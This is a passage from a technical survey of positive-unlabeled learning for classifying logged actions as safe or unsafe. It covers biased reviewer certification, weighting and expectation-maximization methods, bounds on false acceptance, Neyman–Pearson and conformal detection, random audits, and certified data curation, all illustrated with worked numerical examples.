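| B | 280 | 24 | 10 | 240 | 40 |
| C | 240 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 160 |

These numbers are correct, and so is the estimated error of 12% for the rule that accepts A and B. Without the weights, an engineer would estimate that error at 53%, even knowing that π is 0.8, because only 64% of the certificates are of types A and B.

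Weighting can't correct for a type of action that reviewers never certify. In the log where they certified half of the safe type A actions, a tenth of type B and none of type C, the weights for A and B are 2 and 10, which recover 480 and 240 safe actions. Type C has no certificates to multiply, so all 240 of its entries count as unsafe, including the 80 safe ones, and the estimate of π is 0.72. The proof doesn't cover this case because 1/e is undefined when e is zero. The classifier errs toward refusal, but we can't tell from the estimate how many safe actions it wrongly refuses.

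Weighting also adds noise. Reviewers certify 24 type B actions on average in the borderline log, and one more or one fewer changes the estimated number of safe actions by ten. By chance alone, type B would clear the 0.9 cutoff in more than a third of such logs. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis give a limit on the estimator's error that doesn't depend on e. For 1,000 entries and a loss between 0 and 1, it implies that the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. But in the borderline log, the estimated error of the rule that accepts A and B has a standard error of 8.1 points, so the estimate would be off by more than 4.3 points over half the time. The limit doesn't account for the weights, and a certificate with a weight of 10 can change the total far more than an ordinary entry can.

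Using a wrong rate ê instead of the true rate e multiplies the estimated safe probability by e/ê. If ê is 9% for type B instead of 10%, its estimated safe probability rises from 85.7% to 95.2%, and the classifier accepts it. The classifier accepts too much when e is underestimated and refuses too much when e is overestimated. Only the rates for safe cases matter, since unsafe cases have no certificates to weight.

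This makes a record of which entries reviewers opened very useful, even without their verdicts. The opening rate gives a lower limit on the safe probability, as it does in a random audit of the whole log. If reviewers chose at random within each type, the limit holds for each type separately, even if they opened some types more often than others.

### Why the log doesn't reveal the rates

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that the certified share g(x) is the product of e(x) and η(x). The log shows only this product, so a rarely certified type may be rarely safe or rarely checked.

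The assumption that reviewers certified every safe action, and that everything else is unsafe, always fits the data. Gerych and colleagues point out that it is also a valid solution for methods that choose e and η to maximize the probability of the observed data.

The methods below add an assumption that rules out most of these solutions.

### Rates that depend on only a few features

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis assume that e depends on a known subset of the features, which they call propensity attributes. This is realistic if the reviewers never saw the other features, for example because they were collected later.

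Suppose the log also records which of two offices handled each action, and that reviewers certify 40% of the safe actions from the north office and 10% of those from the south office, whatever their type. The certified shares for types A, B and C are 40%, 34.3% and 13.3% in the north and 10%, 8.6% and 3.3% in the south. A method that assumed SCAR for the whole log would divide every share by 40% and estimate that only 25% of type A actions from the south are safe. But SCAR holds within each office, so dividing each office's shares by that office's maximum gives estimates of 100%, 85.7% and 33.3% in both.

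Each office still needs a type that is purely safe. If the south office handled no type A actions, its largest share would be type B's 8.6%, and type B would appear certain to be safe there. Splitting the log also becomes impractical with many attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, and it doesn't work for continuous ones. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis therefore fit two models to the whole log at once, a classifier f(x) for the safe probability and a model of e that uses only the propensity attributes. Their procedure is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the models:

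1. Train f with the uncertified entries as unsafe, giving the two groups equal total weight, and use its output to make a first estimate of e.
2. For each uncertified entry, calculate the probability that it is safe, f(1 − e) / (1 − f e).
3. Retrain f on every entry twice, once as safe with that probability as its weight and once as unsafe with the rest of the weight. Certified entries count as safe with weight 1.
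4. Retrain the model of e to predict which entries have certificates, weighting each entry by its probability of being safe.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the fit to the data and the model of e stop changing.

For type B in the borderline log, the true values are f = 0.857 and e = 0.1. With these values, step 2 gives each of the 256 uncertified entries a 0.844 probability of being safe, or 216 safe entries in total. Adding the 24 certified entries makes 240, and steps 3 and 4 return 0.857 and 0.1 again. But the procedure also returns f = 0.429 and e = 0.2 unchanged, as it does any other pair with the same product. If both models can vary freely from type to type, the starting point determines which solution the procedure reaches. The answer is meaningful only because e is restricted.

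The borderline log violates the restriction because e depends on the type, which also determines the probability of being safe. If the engineer leaves type out of the propensity attributes, e is the same for all types and type C appears 100% safe. If the engineer includes it and splits the log by type, each type is its own group, so its certified share is the group's maximum and all three types appear 100% safe.

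Bekker, Robberechts and Davis add that the procedure works best when the classes are separable. The procedure minimizes an expected loss, which is always zero for a classifier that labels every case positive. When the classes overlap, they advise keeping the estimated e and retraining the classifier with the weighted estimator.

They tested the procedure on eight datasets, adding four artificial yes-or-no attributes to each and hiding labels so that e ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on two or all four of them. They told the procedure which attributes e depended on. Averaged over 25 runs per dataset, its rankings were significantly better than those of two methods that assume SCAR and those of the naive approach, which treats every unlabeled case as negative. The naive approach sometimes beat the SCAR methods. A SCAR method that finds the right share of positives but the wrong region both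 accepts negatives and rejects positives, whereas the naive approach mostly just rejects positives. The researchers report accurate estimates of e, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset and often close to zero. An error below 0.1 is not enough by itself to show accuracy, because always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.09.

### Clearly safe cases certified more often

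Several methods assume that people label the clearest cases most readily. In 2018, He, Liu, Webb and Tao introduced the probabilistic gap, which is the probability that a case is positive minus the probability that it is negative, or 2η − 1. They assume that e rises with the gap, so a safe case that looks unsafe is less likely to get a certificate. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019) make a similar assumption, called invariance of order. Gong, Wang and colleagues summarize it in *Instance-Dependent Positive and Unlabeled Learning with Labeling Bias Estimation* as the assumption that ranking cases by e gives the same order as ranking them by η.

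If e rises with η, so does their product g. A classifier trained to separate certified entries from the rest then ranks cases correctly, although its outputs aren't proportional to the safe probabilities. For example, when reviewers certify the easy cases, the certified shares of types A, B and C are 50%, 8.6% and 0%, which puts the types in the right order. An engineer who knows π could accept the top 80% of entries, which is reasonable if the two mistakes count equally.

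The order doesn't show where a strict cutoff belongs. In that log, type B could be 85.7% safe with an e of 10%, or 20% safe with an e of 43%. In both cases type A is entirely safe with an e of 50%, so the order assumption holds. A risk-based audit breaks the assumption because it gives type C, the most dangerous type, the highest certified share.

Gong and colleagues replace the order assumption with the assumption that e is below 0.5 for every unlabeled case. They model e and η as logistic functions or small neural networks and fit them together by expectation-maximization, without needing π. In the borderline log, the limit on e implies only that at least 20% of type A actions, 17% of type B and 33% of type C are safe. This leaves a wide range of possible values for η, so the estimates also depend heavily on the chosen models.

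If e and η have the same logistic form, exchanging them leaves their product unchanged, so we can't tell from the data which function describes the reviewers and which describes the actions. The limit on e can resolve this. Identifying the functions otherwise depends on the logistic form, which doesn't restrict either one if type is the only feature and each type has its own coefficient. The limit is also wrong wherever reviewers certify more than half of some kind of safe action.

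### Two conditions that determine e

Gerych and colleagues give two conditions under which the data determine e. One is the perfect separability mentioned earlier, which they call the local certainty scenario. It lets the rates vary in any way but assumes that every type with a certificate is entirely safe. A method relying on it would therefore accept type C in any log where reviewers had certified even one type C action. A payment log that omits who authorized each payment violates this condition, however carefully reviewers work.

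The other condition, the probabilistic gap scenario, allows overlap but requires e to be exactly proportional to η, so e = k η for some constant k. There must also be a purely safe region. Then g = k η², the largest g equals k, and

η(x) = √(g(x) / largest g)

This is the square root of the ratio estimate that SCAR methods use. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number itself, so the formula always gives safe probabilities at least as high as SCAR does. Whether that is a correction or a new error depends on how reviewers actually work. The true safe probabilities here are 100%, 85.7% and 33.3%:

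| Share of safe actions certified (A, B, C) | Estimate assuming SCAR | Estimate assuming e = k η |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25% | 100%, 85.7%, 33.3% | 100%, 92.6%, 57.7% |
| 50%, 42.9%, 16.7% | 100%, 73.5%, 11.1% | 100%, 85.7%, 33.3% |
| 50%, 10%, 0% | 100%, 17.1%, 0% | 100%, 41.4%, 0% |
| 10%, 10%, 50% | 60%, 51.4%, 100% | 77.5%, 71.7%, 100% |

When certification is proportional to η, the formula is exact and assuming SCAR is too cautious. When certification is fair, the formula puts type B over the 0.9 cutoff and lets through 40 unsafe actions in every 1,000, so correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can be worse than ignoring one that does.

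Gerych and colleagues tested both methods on six benchmark datasets under two designs. In one, the classes hardly overlapped, and the researchers sorted the positives into 20 groups by distance from their average and gave each group a random labeling rate between 0.1 and 0.9. In the other, they created about 30% overlap and made e proportional to η. They then trained classifiers with the estimated rates as weights. For comparison, they included the expectation-maximization procedure and a method that assumes a constant e. Averaging their results over the six datasets gives these error rates:

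| Method | Random rates, little overlap | Rates proportional to η, 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Local certainty | 22% | 42% |
| Probabilistic gap | 31% | 26% |
| Expectation-maximization | 30% | 37% |
| Constant e | 40% | 44% |

Each of the two new methods did best where its own assumption held and lost much of its advantage where it didn't. On the Adult dataset of census records, the error of the local certainty method rose from 35% to 75%. That is roughly the error of a classifier that accepts everything if about a quarter of the cases are positive, as in the original data. When the classes overlap, the method estimates g instead of e, which makes the weights too large and every kind of case with a certificate look safe. Yet it was second best at estimating e in that design, so a good average estimate of e doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

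### Moving the cutoff

Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, avoid estimating e. They combine results from robust statistics with a new assumption about which positives people label. They show that this assumption is more general than several common ones, and report better predictions and shorter running times than existing methods.

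Adjusting a cutoff is easier than recovering every probability, and it can succeed even when the order assumption fails. Suppose the aim is to accept every type that is more than 50% safe, and reviewers certify 10% of the safe type A actions, 40% of type B and 20% of type C. The certified shares are 10%, 34.3% and 6.7%. Type B wrongly ranks above type A, but any cutoff between 6.7% and 10% correctly accepts both and refuses type C. A cutoff on the certified share can work whenever every type that should pass has a larger share than every type that shouldn't. The borderline log fails this condition because type C has a larger share than type A.

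### Weights from causal inference

Researchers who study a treatment's effects outside a randomized trial often weight each person by one over the probability of the treatment that person received. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PUe*, adapt a version of this method to PU learning with neural networks. They divide each certificate's weight, 1/e, by the sum of these weights, so that the weights add up to one, then multiply each by a known π.

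The division cancels any error factor that all the rates share. If an engineer guesses that reviewers certified 5%, 5% and 25% of the safe actions in the borderline log, when the true rates are 10%, 10% and 50%, the unnormalized weights imply 1,600 safe actions in a log of 1,000. Normalization cancels the factor of two, so the safe probabilities are correct if π is correct. On images of handwritten digits, normalization raised the accuracy of one method from 91.0% to 92.5%.

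PUe's weak point is its estimate of e. It trains a network to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones, with a penalty that keeps the sum of the network's outputs close to the number of labeled cases. An accurate network of this kind outputs g, which equals e only where every case is safe. In the borderline log, the weights would be proportional to 10, 11.7 and 6, so the weighted certificates would have the same mix of types as the log. With π = 0.8, every type would then appear 80% safe. The researchers call Gerych and colleagues' conditions "too strict", but their estimate of e is exact only when one of those conditions, separable classes, holds.

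Their main image tests were close to that condition. In one, 1,000 labeled pictures of vehicles came from four classes in varying proportions, and the pool was 50,000 pictures of vehicles and animals. They added PUe to an existing method called Dist-PU:

| Share of labels from each vehicle class | Accuracy without PUe | Accuracy with PUe |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| 10%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
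| 72%, 15%, 10%, 3% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| 8%, 86%, 2%, 4% | 86.7% | 88.2% |

With fair labeling, the correction neither helped nor harmed. The gain was largest with the third set of proportions and smaller with the most lopsided one, where some classes had too few labels to weight reliably. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the gain in the second row could be due to chance. In the third row, the share of positives that the classifier accepted rose from 80.0% to 86.5%, while the share of accepted cases that were negative fell only from 19.1% to 17.9%, so most of the benefit came from rejecting fewer positives. Using the true rates instead of estimates didn't always improve results, and with Dist-PU it made them slightly worse on both the digits and the photographs.

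### Negatives that stay the same

All these methods assume that every kind of safe case has some chance of a certificate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, drops that requirement and relies instead on the unsafe cases staying the same. The certificates come from an old system, and the method needs a pool from that system as well as the new one, with π for both. The old certificates must also be a fair sample of the old safe cases. Its simplest version has three steps:

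1. Train an ordinary PU classifier on the old certificates and the old pool.
2. Weight each case in the old pool by the probability that it is unsafe. The weighted cases stand in for a sample of unsafe ones.
3. Train a new classifier on this stand-in sample and the new pool, with the classes reversed, so that unsafe cases are the verified ones.

In the old data from the three-type example, 0% of unsafe actions are type A, 20% are type B and 80% are type C. Suppose that 60% of the new system's actions are safe, half of them type B and half a new type, D. The new pool is then 38% type B, 32% type C and 30% type D. Unsafe type B actions make up 8% of the pool and unsafe type C actions make up 32%. Subtracting these leaves 79% of type B actions, no type C actions and all type D actions as safe. These results are correct even though nobody has ever certified a type D action.

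But the method gets these results by treating anything unlike the old unsafe actions as safe. Suppose attackers switch half of the unsafe actions to type D. Type D then makes up 50% of the pool and is only 60% safe, but the method still rates it 100% safe. Accepting it lets through 200 unsafe actions for every 1,000 in the pool. The one warning sign is that the subtraction now leaves type C with −16% of the pool. A training procedure that replaces negative values with zero or their absolute value could easily hide this sign.

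Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the three-step version with Kiryo and colleagues' corrected estimator, which assumes SCAR. Each figure is the average error over 100 trials:

| Dataset | Same positives: three-step | Same positives: SCAR | Different positives: three-step | Different positives: SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.6% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 16.7% | 14.1% | 5.6% | 35.3% |
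| Photographs | 15.5% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 47.5% |

The tests with different positives used fewer classes, so the two methods can be compared only within each pair. The three-step method was far better when the labeled positives shared no classes with the new positives, and worse when nothing had changed. The negatives stayed the same in all of these tests.

A test with email was closer to real conditions. The researchers trained on messages from 2005, with spam as the positive class, and tested on messages from 2007. The ordinary mail also differed between the two years, because most of the 2005 messages came from the company Enron and most of the 2007 messages came from a university server. When half of the messages in each pool were spam, the three-step method had an error of 25.1% and the SCAR method had an error of 40.5%. A classifier trained on labeled messages from 2007 had an error of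 0.6%.

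## Limiting how many unsafe cases are accepted

An engineer accountable for unsafe actions will want a tight limit on how many of them a finished classifier accepts. Under SCAR, the engineer can use the certificates to estimate directly what share of safe actions the classifier refuses. But if π is unknown, certificates and a pool give only a loose limit on the share of unsafe actions the classifier accepts.

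### Four error rates

Let T be the share of held-out certified cases that a classifier accepts, and U the share of the pool that it accepts. Under SCAR, T is also the share of safe cases that it accepts, so the false refusal rate is 1 − T. The accepted part of the pool is made up of safe cases, πT, and unsafe ones, which are 1 − π times the false acceptance rate F:

U = πT + (1 − π)F

Rearranging gives the false acceptance rate, and dividing πT by U gives the safe share of the accepted cases, so

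F = (U − πT) / (1 − π)

unsafe share = 1 − πT / U

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove both formulas. For the rule that accepts types A and B in the three-type example, T is 0.9 and U is 0.76. The same data fit a pool that is 80% safe and one that is 50% safe:

| Error rate | Formula | If π = 0.8 | If π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
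| False refusal rate | 1 − T | 10% | 10% |
| Safe share of the refused cases | π(1 − T) / (1 − U) | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| False acceptance rate | (U − πT) / (1 − π) | 20% | 62% |
| Unsafe share of the accepted cases | 1 − πT / U | 5.3% | 40.8% |

For any classifier that does better than chance, the false acceptance rate and the unsafe share both fall as π rises. Guaranteeing that both are small therefore requires a lower limit on π, but the data give only an upper limit, κ, because relabeling some safe cases as unsafe never changes the pool. With κ = 0.8, we can conclude from the data that this rule accepts at least 20% of the unsafe actions, but not that it accepts less than 62%.

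The usual summary of ranking quality has the same gap. Researchers often measure how well a classifier ranks certified cases above pool cases, and Jain and colleagues give the conversion to the area under the curve for safe against unsafe cases:

true area = (measured area − π/2) / (1 − π)

In the three-type example, the measured area is 0.582, which looks barely better than guessing. The true area is 0.91 if π is 0.8 and 0.66 if π is 0.5.

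They also extend the formulas to cover wrong certificates. If a share β of the certificates is correct, the false acceptance rate is (βU − πT) / (β − π), where T is still the share of certificates that the classifier accepts. When one certificate in ten goes to an unsafe action, T drops to 0.83, and the formula gives the correct 20%. Assuming that every certificate was correct, with the same π, would give 48%. When π is known, ignoring wrong certificates makes a classifier look worse than it is, which is less harmful than making it look better. The correction is sensitive to noise because it divides by β − π, which is only 0.1 here.

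### A limit that doesn't depend on π

If T is at least U, then F is at most U, which limits false acceptances whatever π is. This is because U is a weighted average of T and F, so it lies between them.

A classifier that accepts 76% of the pool and 90% of the certified cases therefore accepts at most 76% of unsafe cases. The limit for type A alone is 48%. No tighter limit is possible without information about π, because F approaches U as π approaches zero.

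Researchers who treat the whole pool as unsafe and report U as the false acceptance rate therefore overstate that rate, as long as their classifier beats chance. But relying on this limit can mean refusing most safe actions. To be sure of accepting at most 5% of unsafe actions, an engineer would have to accept at most 5% of the pool. If 80% of the pool is safe, that means refusing at least 94% of the safe actions.

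The limit also depends on fair certification. In the log where reviewers concentrated on borderline cases, type C makes up 24% of the pool and 35.7% of the certificates. According to the limit, a rule that accepts only type C would accept at most 24% of unsafe actions, but it actually accepts 80%.

### Capping false refusals

Neyman–Pearson classification minimizes one kind of error while keeping the other below a set level. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the example of malware detection, where a detector should catch as much malware as possible without raising too many false alarms. The engineer screening actions would like to cap false acceptances and then refuse as few safe actions as possible. PU data instead support capping false refusals and then accepting as few unsafe actions as possible.

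Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove that this version needs no estimate of π. (They call unsafe cases "novelties" and use π for the share of novelties.) Suppose the cap on false refusals is 10%, so T is 0.9. Then

U = 0.9π + (1 − π)F

The term 0.9π is the same for every classifier with that T, so the one that accepts the least of the pool also accepts the fewest unsafe cases. This requires only that the pool contain some unsafe cases. Any algorithm for Neyman–Pearson classification can then train on the certified cases as one class and the pool as the other. Accepting every certified case and as little of the pool as possible is the version where the cap on rejected certified cases is zero.

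In the three-type example, a 10% cap again leads to accepting A and B, which is the best choice whether π is 0.8 or 0.5. Repeating this with other caps produces a list of the best classifiers: type A alone, then A and B, then everything. An engineer who wants to accept at most 5% of unsafe actions still can't tell where on the list to stop, because accepting type A alone lets through no unsafe actions if π is 0.8 but 36% if π is 0.5.

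With finite samples, the chosen classifier may accept slightly too much of the pool or refuse slightly too many safe cases. Blanchard, Lee and Scott show how much this matters. If it accepts a share d more of the pool than the best classifier and exceeds the cap by ε, its false acceptance rate is higher than the best possible by at most

(d + πε) / (1 − π)

Accepting one percentage point too much of the pool can add five points to the false acceptance rate when 20% of the pool is unsafe, and 100 points when 1% is. The unsafe share of the accepted cases is much less sensitive, because the limit on its error is the sampling error divided by the share of cases accepted, and that share stays large when unsafe cases are rare.

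The sampling error usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case for a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 3 or more, even if the learner knows the capped class's exact distribution. If the classifiers are nested, such as different cutoffs on a single score, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, or faster.

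### Flagging unsafe cases with few false alarms

Another approach starts by assuming that every case in the pool is safe and flags those for which the certificates make this implausible. Statisticians call this novelty or outlier detection. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, propose a procedure called AdaDetect:

1. Split the certified cases into a training part and a comparison part.
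2. Train a classifier to tell the training part from a mixture of the comparison part and the pool. A case that looks as though it came from the mixture is more suspicious.
3. For each pool case, count the comparison cases that are at least as suspicious, add one, and divide by the size of the comparison part plus one. The result is the case's p-value.
4. Sort the p-values of the m pool cases. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and flag the k cases with the smallest p-values.

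Step 4 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. It keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of safe cases among the flagged ones, below α. This holds however many cases there are and however bad the classifier is, because the training in step 2 never distinguishes comparison cases from pool cases. A safe pool case is therefore as likely as any comparison case to get a high score.

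All the p-values depend on the same comparison cases, so they are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on this family of methods, calls this dependence the main challenge. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proved that the dependence is harmless when the scores are learned from certified cases alone, and Marandon and colleagues extended the result to scores that also use the pool. Bates and colleagues call the guarantee "relatively weak" because it averages over possible sets of certified cases. The share of false alarms can be higher with an unlucky set, so they also construct p-values that remain valid for the particular set in use.

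The guarantee concerns safe cases among those the procedure flags and does not limit how many unsafe cases it misses. Suppose the comparison part has 200 certificates and the pool has the 1,000 actions of the three-type example. Twenty comparison cases are type C, so every type C action has a p-value of 21/201, or 0.104. Flagging all 240 of them with α = 0.1 would require a p-value of at most 0.024, so the procedure flags nothing. All 200 unsafe actions remain in the pool, and the guarantee still holds because there are no false alarms. With α = 0.45, the procedure flags every type C action, catching 160 unsafe actions but missing the 40 of type B.

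The table of error rates shows that the safe share of the refused cases rises with π. Statisticians can therefore cap this share with an upper limit on π, which the data provide. Capping the unsafe share of the accepted cases in the same way would mean testing whether each case is unsafe, which requires a reference sample of unsafe cases.

### Rare hazards

Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe, and a classifier accepts 90% of safe actions and 20% of unsafe ones. T is then 0.9 and U is 0.89993, so the unsafe actions make a difference of only 0.00007. With 10,000 certificates, the standard error of T is 0.003, 43 times that difference. Reducing the standard error of T − U to 0.00007 would take about 37 million certificates and as many pool entries.

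A tiny error in π has the same effect. If the true π is 0.9999, using 0.9998 raises the estimated false acceptance rate from 20% to 55%, and using 0.99995 lowers it to −50%.

Rare hazards are easier to find if they look unlike anything safe. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, worked out how many comparison cases the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs. With n comparison cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), and to flag k cases the procedure needs p-values of at most αk/m. It therefore needs roughly

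n = m / (αk)

comparison cases, where k is the number of unsafe cases distinctive enough to detect. In a pool of a million actions with 100 such cases and α = 0.1, that is 100,000 certificates. If a fifth of the pool were detectably unsafe, 50 would be enough. Their own application is the search for faint galaxies in telescope images, where they had 3.3 million candidates to test and about as many comparison values, taken from the same images.

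If the pool contains no unsafe cases at all, it is just another sample of safe ones, and a classifier trained to separate it from the certificates can only guess. Blanchard, Lee and Scott measured this on 18 datasets by varying the unsafe share of the pool. They compared their method with one that learned from the certified cases alone and with a hybrid that adds artificial points, spread evenly over the feature space, to the pool. Averaging their results over the datasets gives these areas under the curve:

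| Unsafe share of the pool | Certified cases alone | Certified cases and pool | Hybrid, with half as many artificial points as pool cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Some of these pools were so small that they contained fewer than ten unsafe cases. A larger pool would probably have helped at 10%, but no pool size would help at 0%.

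The artificial points also help with hazards that neither sample contains. In a region with no certified or pool cases, all the points are artificial, so the hybrid treats any new case there as suspicious. But every method described so far would accept a new hazard that looks like a type A action and appears in neither sample.

An engineer also cannot confirm from the pool that a hazard is absent. If the pool differs from the certificates by more than chance allows, the engineer can conclude that it contains unsafe cases. Finding no difference is not evidence that it contains none, because the unsafe cases may be too few or too similar to the safe ones. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that when features are continuous, no useful upper limit on the unsafe share can be valid for every distribution, even under irreducibility.

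### What a few random audits add

Reviewing some of the accepted actions, and recording the failures as well as the passes, gives a much tighter limit. Suppose reviewers draw n accepted actions at random and find that all of them are safe. If a share q of the accepted actions is unsafe, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q for which the chance is still 5% is an upper limit with 95% confidence:

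q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Limit on the unsafe share of accepted actions | Audits needed if all are clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

This calculation uses neither π nor SCAR. A few audits can also answer questions that no amount of unlabeled data could. If π is 0.5 in the three-type example, 37.5% of type A actions are unsafe, and ten chosen at random would all be safe less than 1% of the time. Auditing ten random type A actions and finding them all safe would therefore nearly rule out π = 0.5.

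An engineer can also turn the audit into a limit on the false acceptance rate. If a share q of the accepted actions is unsafe, unsafe accepted actions make up qU of the pool, and

F = qU / (1 − π)

This F rises with π, so the data's upper limit on π is the useful one here. Suppose the classifier accepts only type A, and reviewers audit 300 of those actions without finding an unsafe one. Then q is at most 1%, U is 0.48 and 1 − π is at least 0.2, so the classifier accepts at most 2.4% of unsafe actions. Without the audit, the data could not rule out a rate of 36%.

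The reviewers have to choose the actions at random and judge each one. Counting any undecided action as unsafe keeps the limit valid. Finding one unsafe action among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to actions like those in the audited log, so it no longer holds if attackers change what they do.

Once audits have found enough unsafe actions, an engineer can also use them to cap false acceptances directly. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) introduced the umbrella algorithm, a general procedure that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write out in full in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. It sets aside some examples of the class whose error matters most, ranks them by the classifier's score, and moves the cutoff until the chance of exceeding the cap is small enough. To accept at most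 10% of unsafe cases with 90% confidence, the engineer needs at least 22 unsafe examples that were not used to train the classifier. With 22, the cutoff has to exclude all of them. With 50, one may score above the cutoff.

A random audit would need about 110 entries to find 22 unsafe actions in a log that is 20% unsafe, and about 220,000 if one action in 10,000 is unsafe. For hazards that rare, auditing the accepted actions takes fewer audits. Still, the table shows that it takes almost 30,000 audits that find nothing unsafe to establish that no more than one accepted action in 10,000 is unsafe.

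### Certifying a selection of logged data

An engineer can't simply audit several cutoffs and keep the loosest that passes, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, solve this problem for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy for choosing actions from logged data without new trials. Their log consists of complete runs by simulated robots. A run is unsafe if its total penalty, for example for entering hazardous areas, exceeds a set limit.

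They first train a score on comparisons of short clips, where the label says only which clip is safer, and give each run its average score. Then they choose a cutoff:

1. List the candidate cutoffs, from one that selects the top 15% of runs to one that selects the top 70%.
2. Draw 200 runs at random and ask of each only whether it exceeded the budget.
3. Start with the strictest cutoff. Among the audited runs that it selects, count the unsafe ones, and test whether the whole selection could be more than 25% unsafe.
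4. If the test rules that out with 90% confidence, move to the next cutoff. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cutoff that passed. If the strictest cutoff fails, refuse to certify anything.

Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order removes the problem of repeated chances to certify a bad selection. The procedure can certify one only if it passes the first bad cutoff it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The proof's only assumption about the score is that it was fixed before the audit, so a PU classifier's output would also work.

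In a log of 1,000 actions from the three-type example, 200 random audits would cover about 96 type A actions and 56 type B actions. None of the audited type A actions would be unsafe, and about eight of the type B actions would be. With a limit of 10% on the unsafe share, the procedure would typically certify accepting both A and B, since 5.3% of those actions are unsafe. With a limit of 5%, it would certify only A. Type B is 14% unsafe and would fail the 0.9 cutoff on its own, but the limit applies to the selection as a whole, and including the type A actions lowers the overall unsafe share.

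Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks, and it certified a selection on four of them. On the rest, it returned a cautious selection marked as uncertified. With a limit of 10% on the unsafe share, it certified almost nothing, and with a limit of 5%, it certified nothing. The small number of audits explains much of this. About 30 of the 200 audited runs fall in the top 15%, but ruling out a 5% unsafe share with 90% confidence takes about 45 audited runs that are all safe, so the method would almost never certify even a perfectly safe selection.

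The researchers checked the guarantee by repeating the random audit 2,000 times for each combination of task, training run and audit size. In the worst case, 7.8% of audits certified a selection that was over the limit, below the allowed 10%. But these percentages are shares of all audits, including those that issue no certificate. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, fewer than 1% of audits produced a certificate, and every one of those certificates was wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence if the procedure rarely issues one for that kind of data. To limit the share of certificates that are wrong, Haroon and Fleming suggest dividing the allowed 10% by the estimated chance of certification. If half of all audits would lead to a certificate, at most a fifth of the certificates are wrong.

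The certificate covers the selected data but not a policy trained on them. Policies trained to copy the selected runs kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including most of those without a certificate. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy that copied them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even training only on runs within budget produced policies that exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks.

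To limit the cost of a policy itself, someone has to run it and audit the results. Haroon and Fleming did this, using the same yes-or-no judgment on each run. Over the 15 tasks, they estimated that the chance of exceeding the budget was 22.4% for policies trained on the selections and 62.7% for policies that copied the whole log. All the judgments came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the results don't reflect mistakes by human reviewers.

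## How the methods compare in experiments

To compare learning methods, researchers usually start with a dataset whose labels are all known. They hide all the negative labels and some of the positive ones, train each method on the resulting data, and test the classifiers against the true labels. This measures the classifiers' actual accuracy, but the comparison is realistic only if nobody uses the hidden labels before the final test.

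Researchers usually choose a neural network's settings, such as the size of each training step and when to stop, by comparing accuracy on a separate validation set. Wang and colleagues report that work on PU learning has usually assumed a validation set with labeled negatives, and that some methods also use one during training. Someone with only verified positives and unlabeled data can't do either. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, review how 51 articles evaluated their classifiers and point out that many standard measures can't be calculated precisely without full labels.

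### Choosing a model without negatives

Several scores need only held-out certified cases and a pool. As before, let T be the share of certified cases that a classifier accepts and U the share of the pool that it accepts. Lee and Liu proposed this score in 2003:

T² / U

The share of accepted cases that are safe is πT / U, and the share of safe cases that are accepted is T. Their product is π times this score. Because π is the same for every classifier, ranking classifiers by the score gives the same order as ranking them by the product, even when π is unknown.

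Wang and colleagues recommend two other scores. The first, proxy accuracy, is

2πT + (1 − U)

Proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π, the proportion of positives, apart from sampling error. Computing it requires a value for π, and if the labeled and unlabeled examples come from a single dataset, the unlabeled set U must also include the labeled positives. The second measure, proxy AUC, is the area under the ROC curve when the unlabeled examples are treated as negatives. It doesn't require π, and it ranks classifiers in the same order as the true AUC if the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives (the SCAR assumption).

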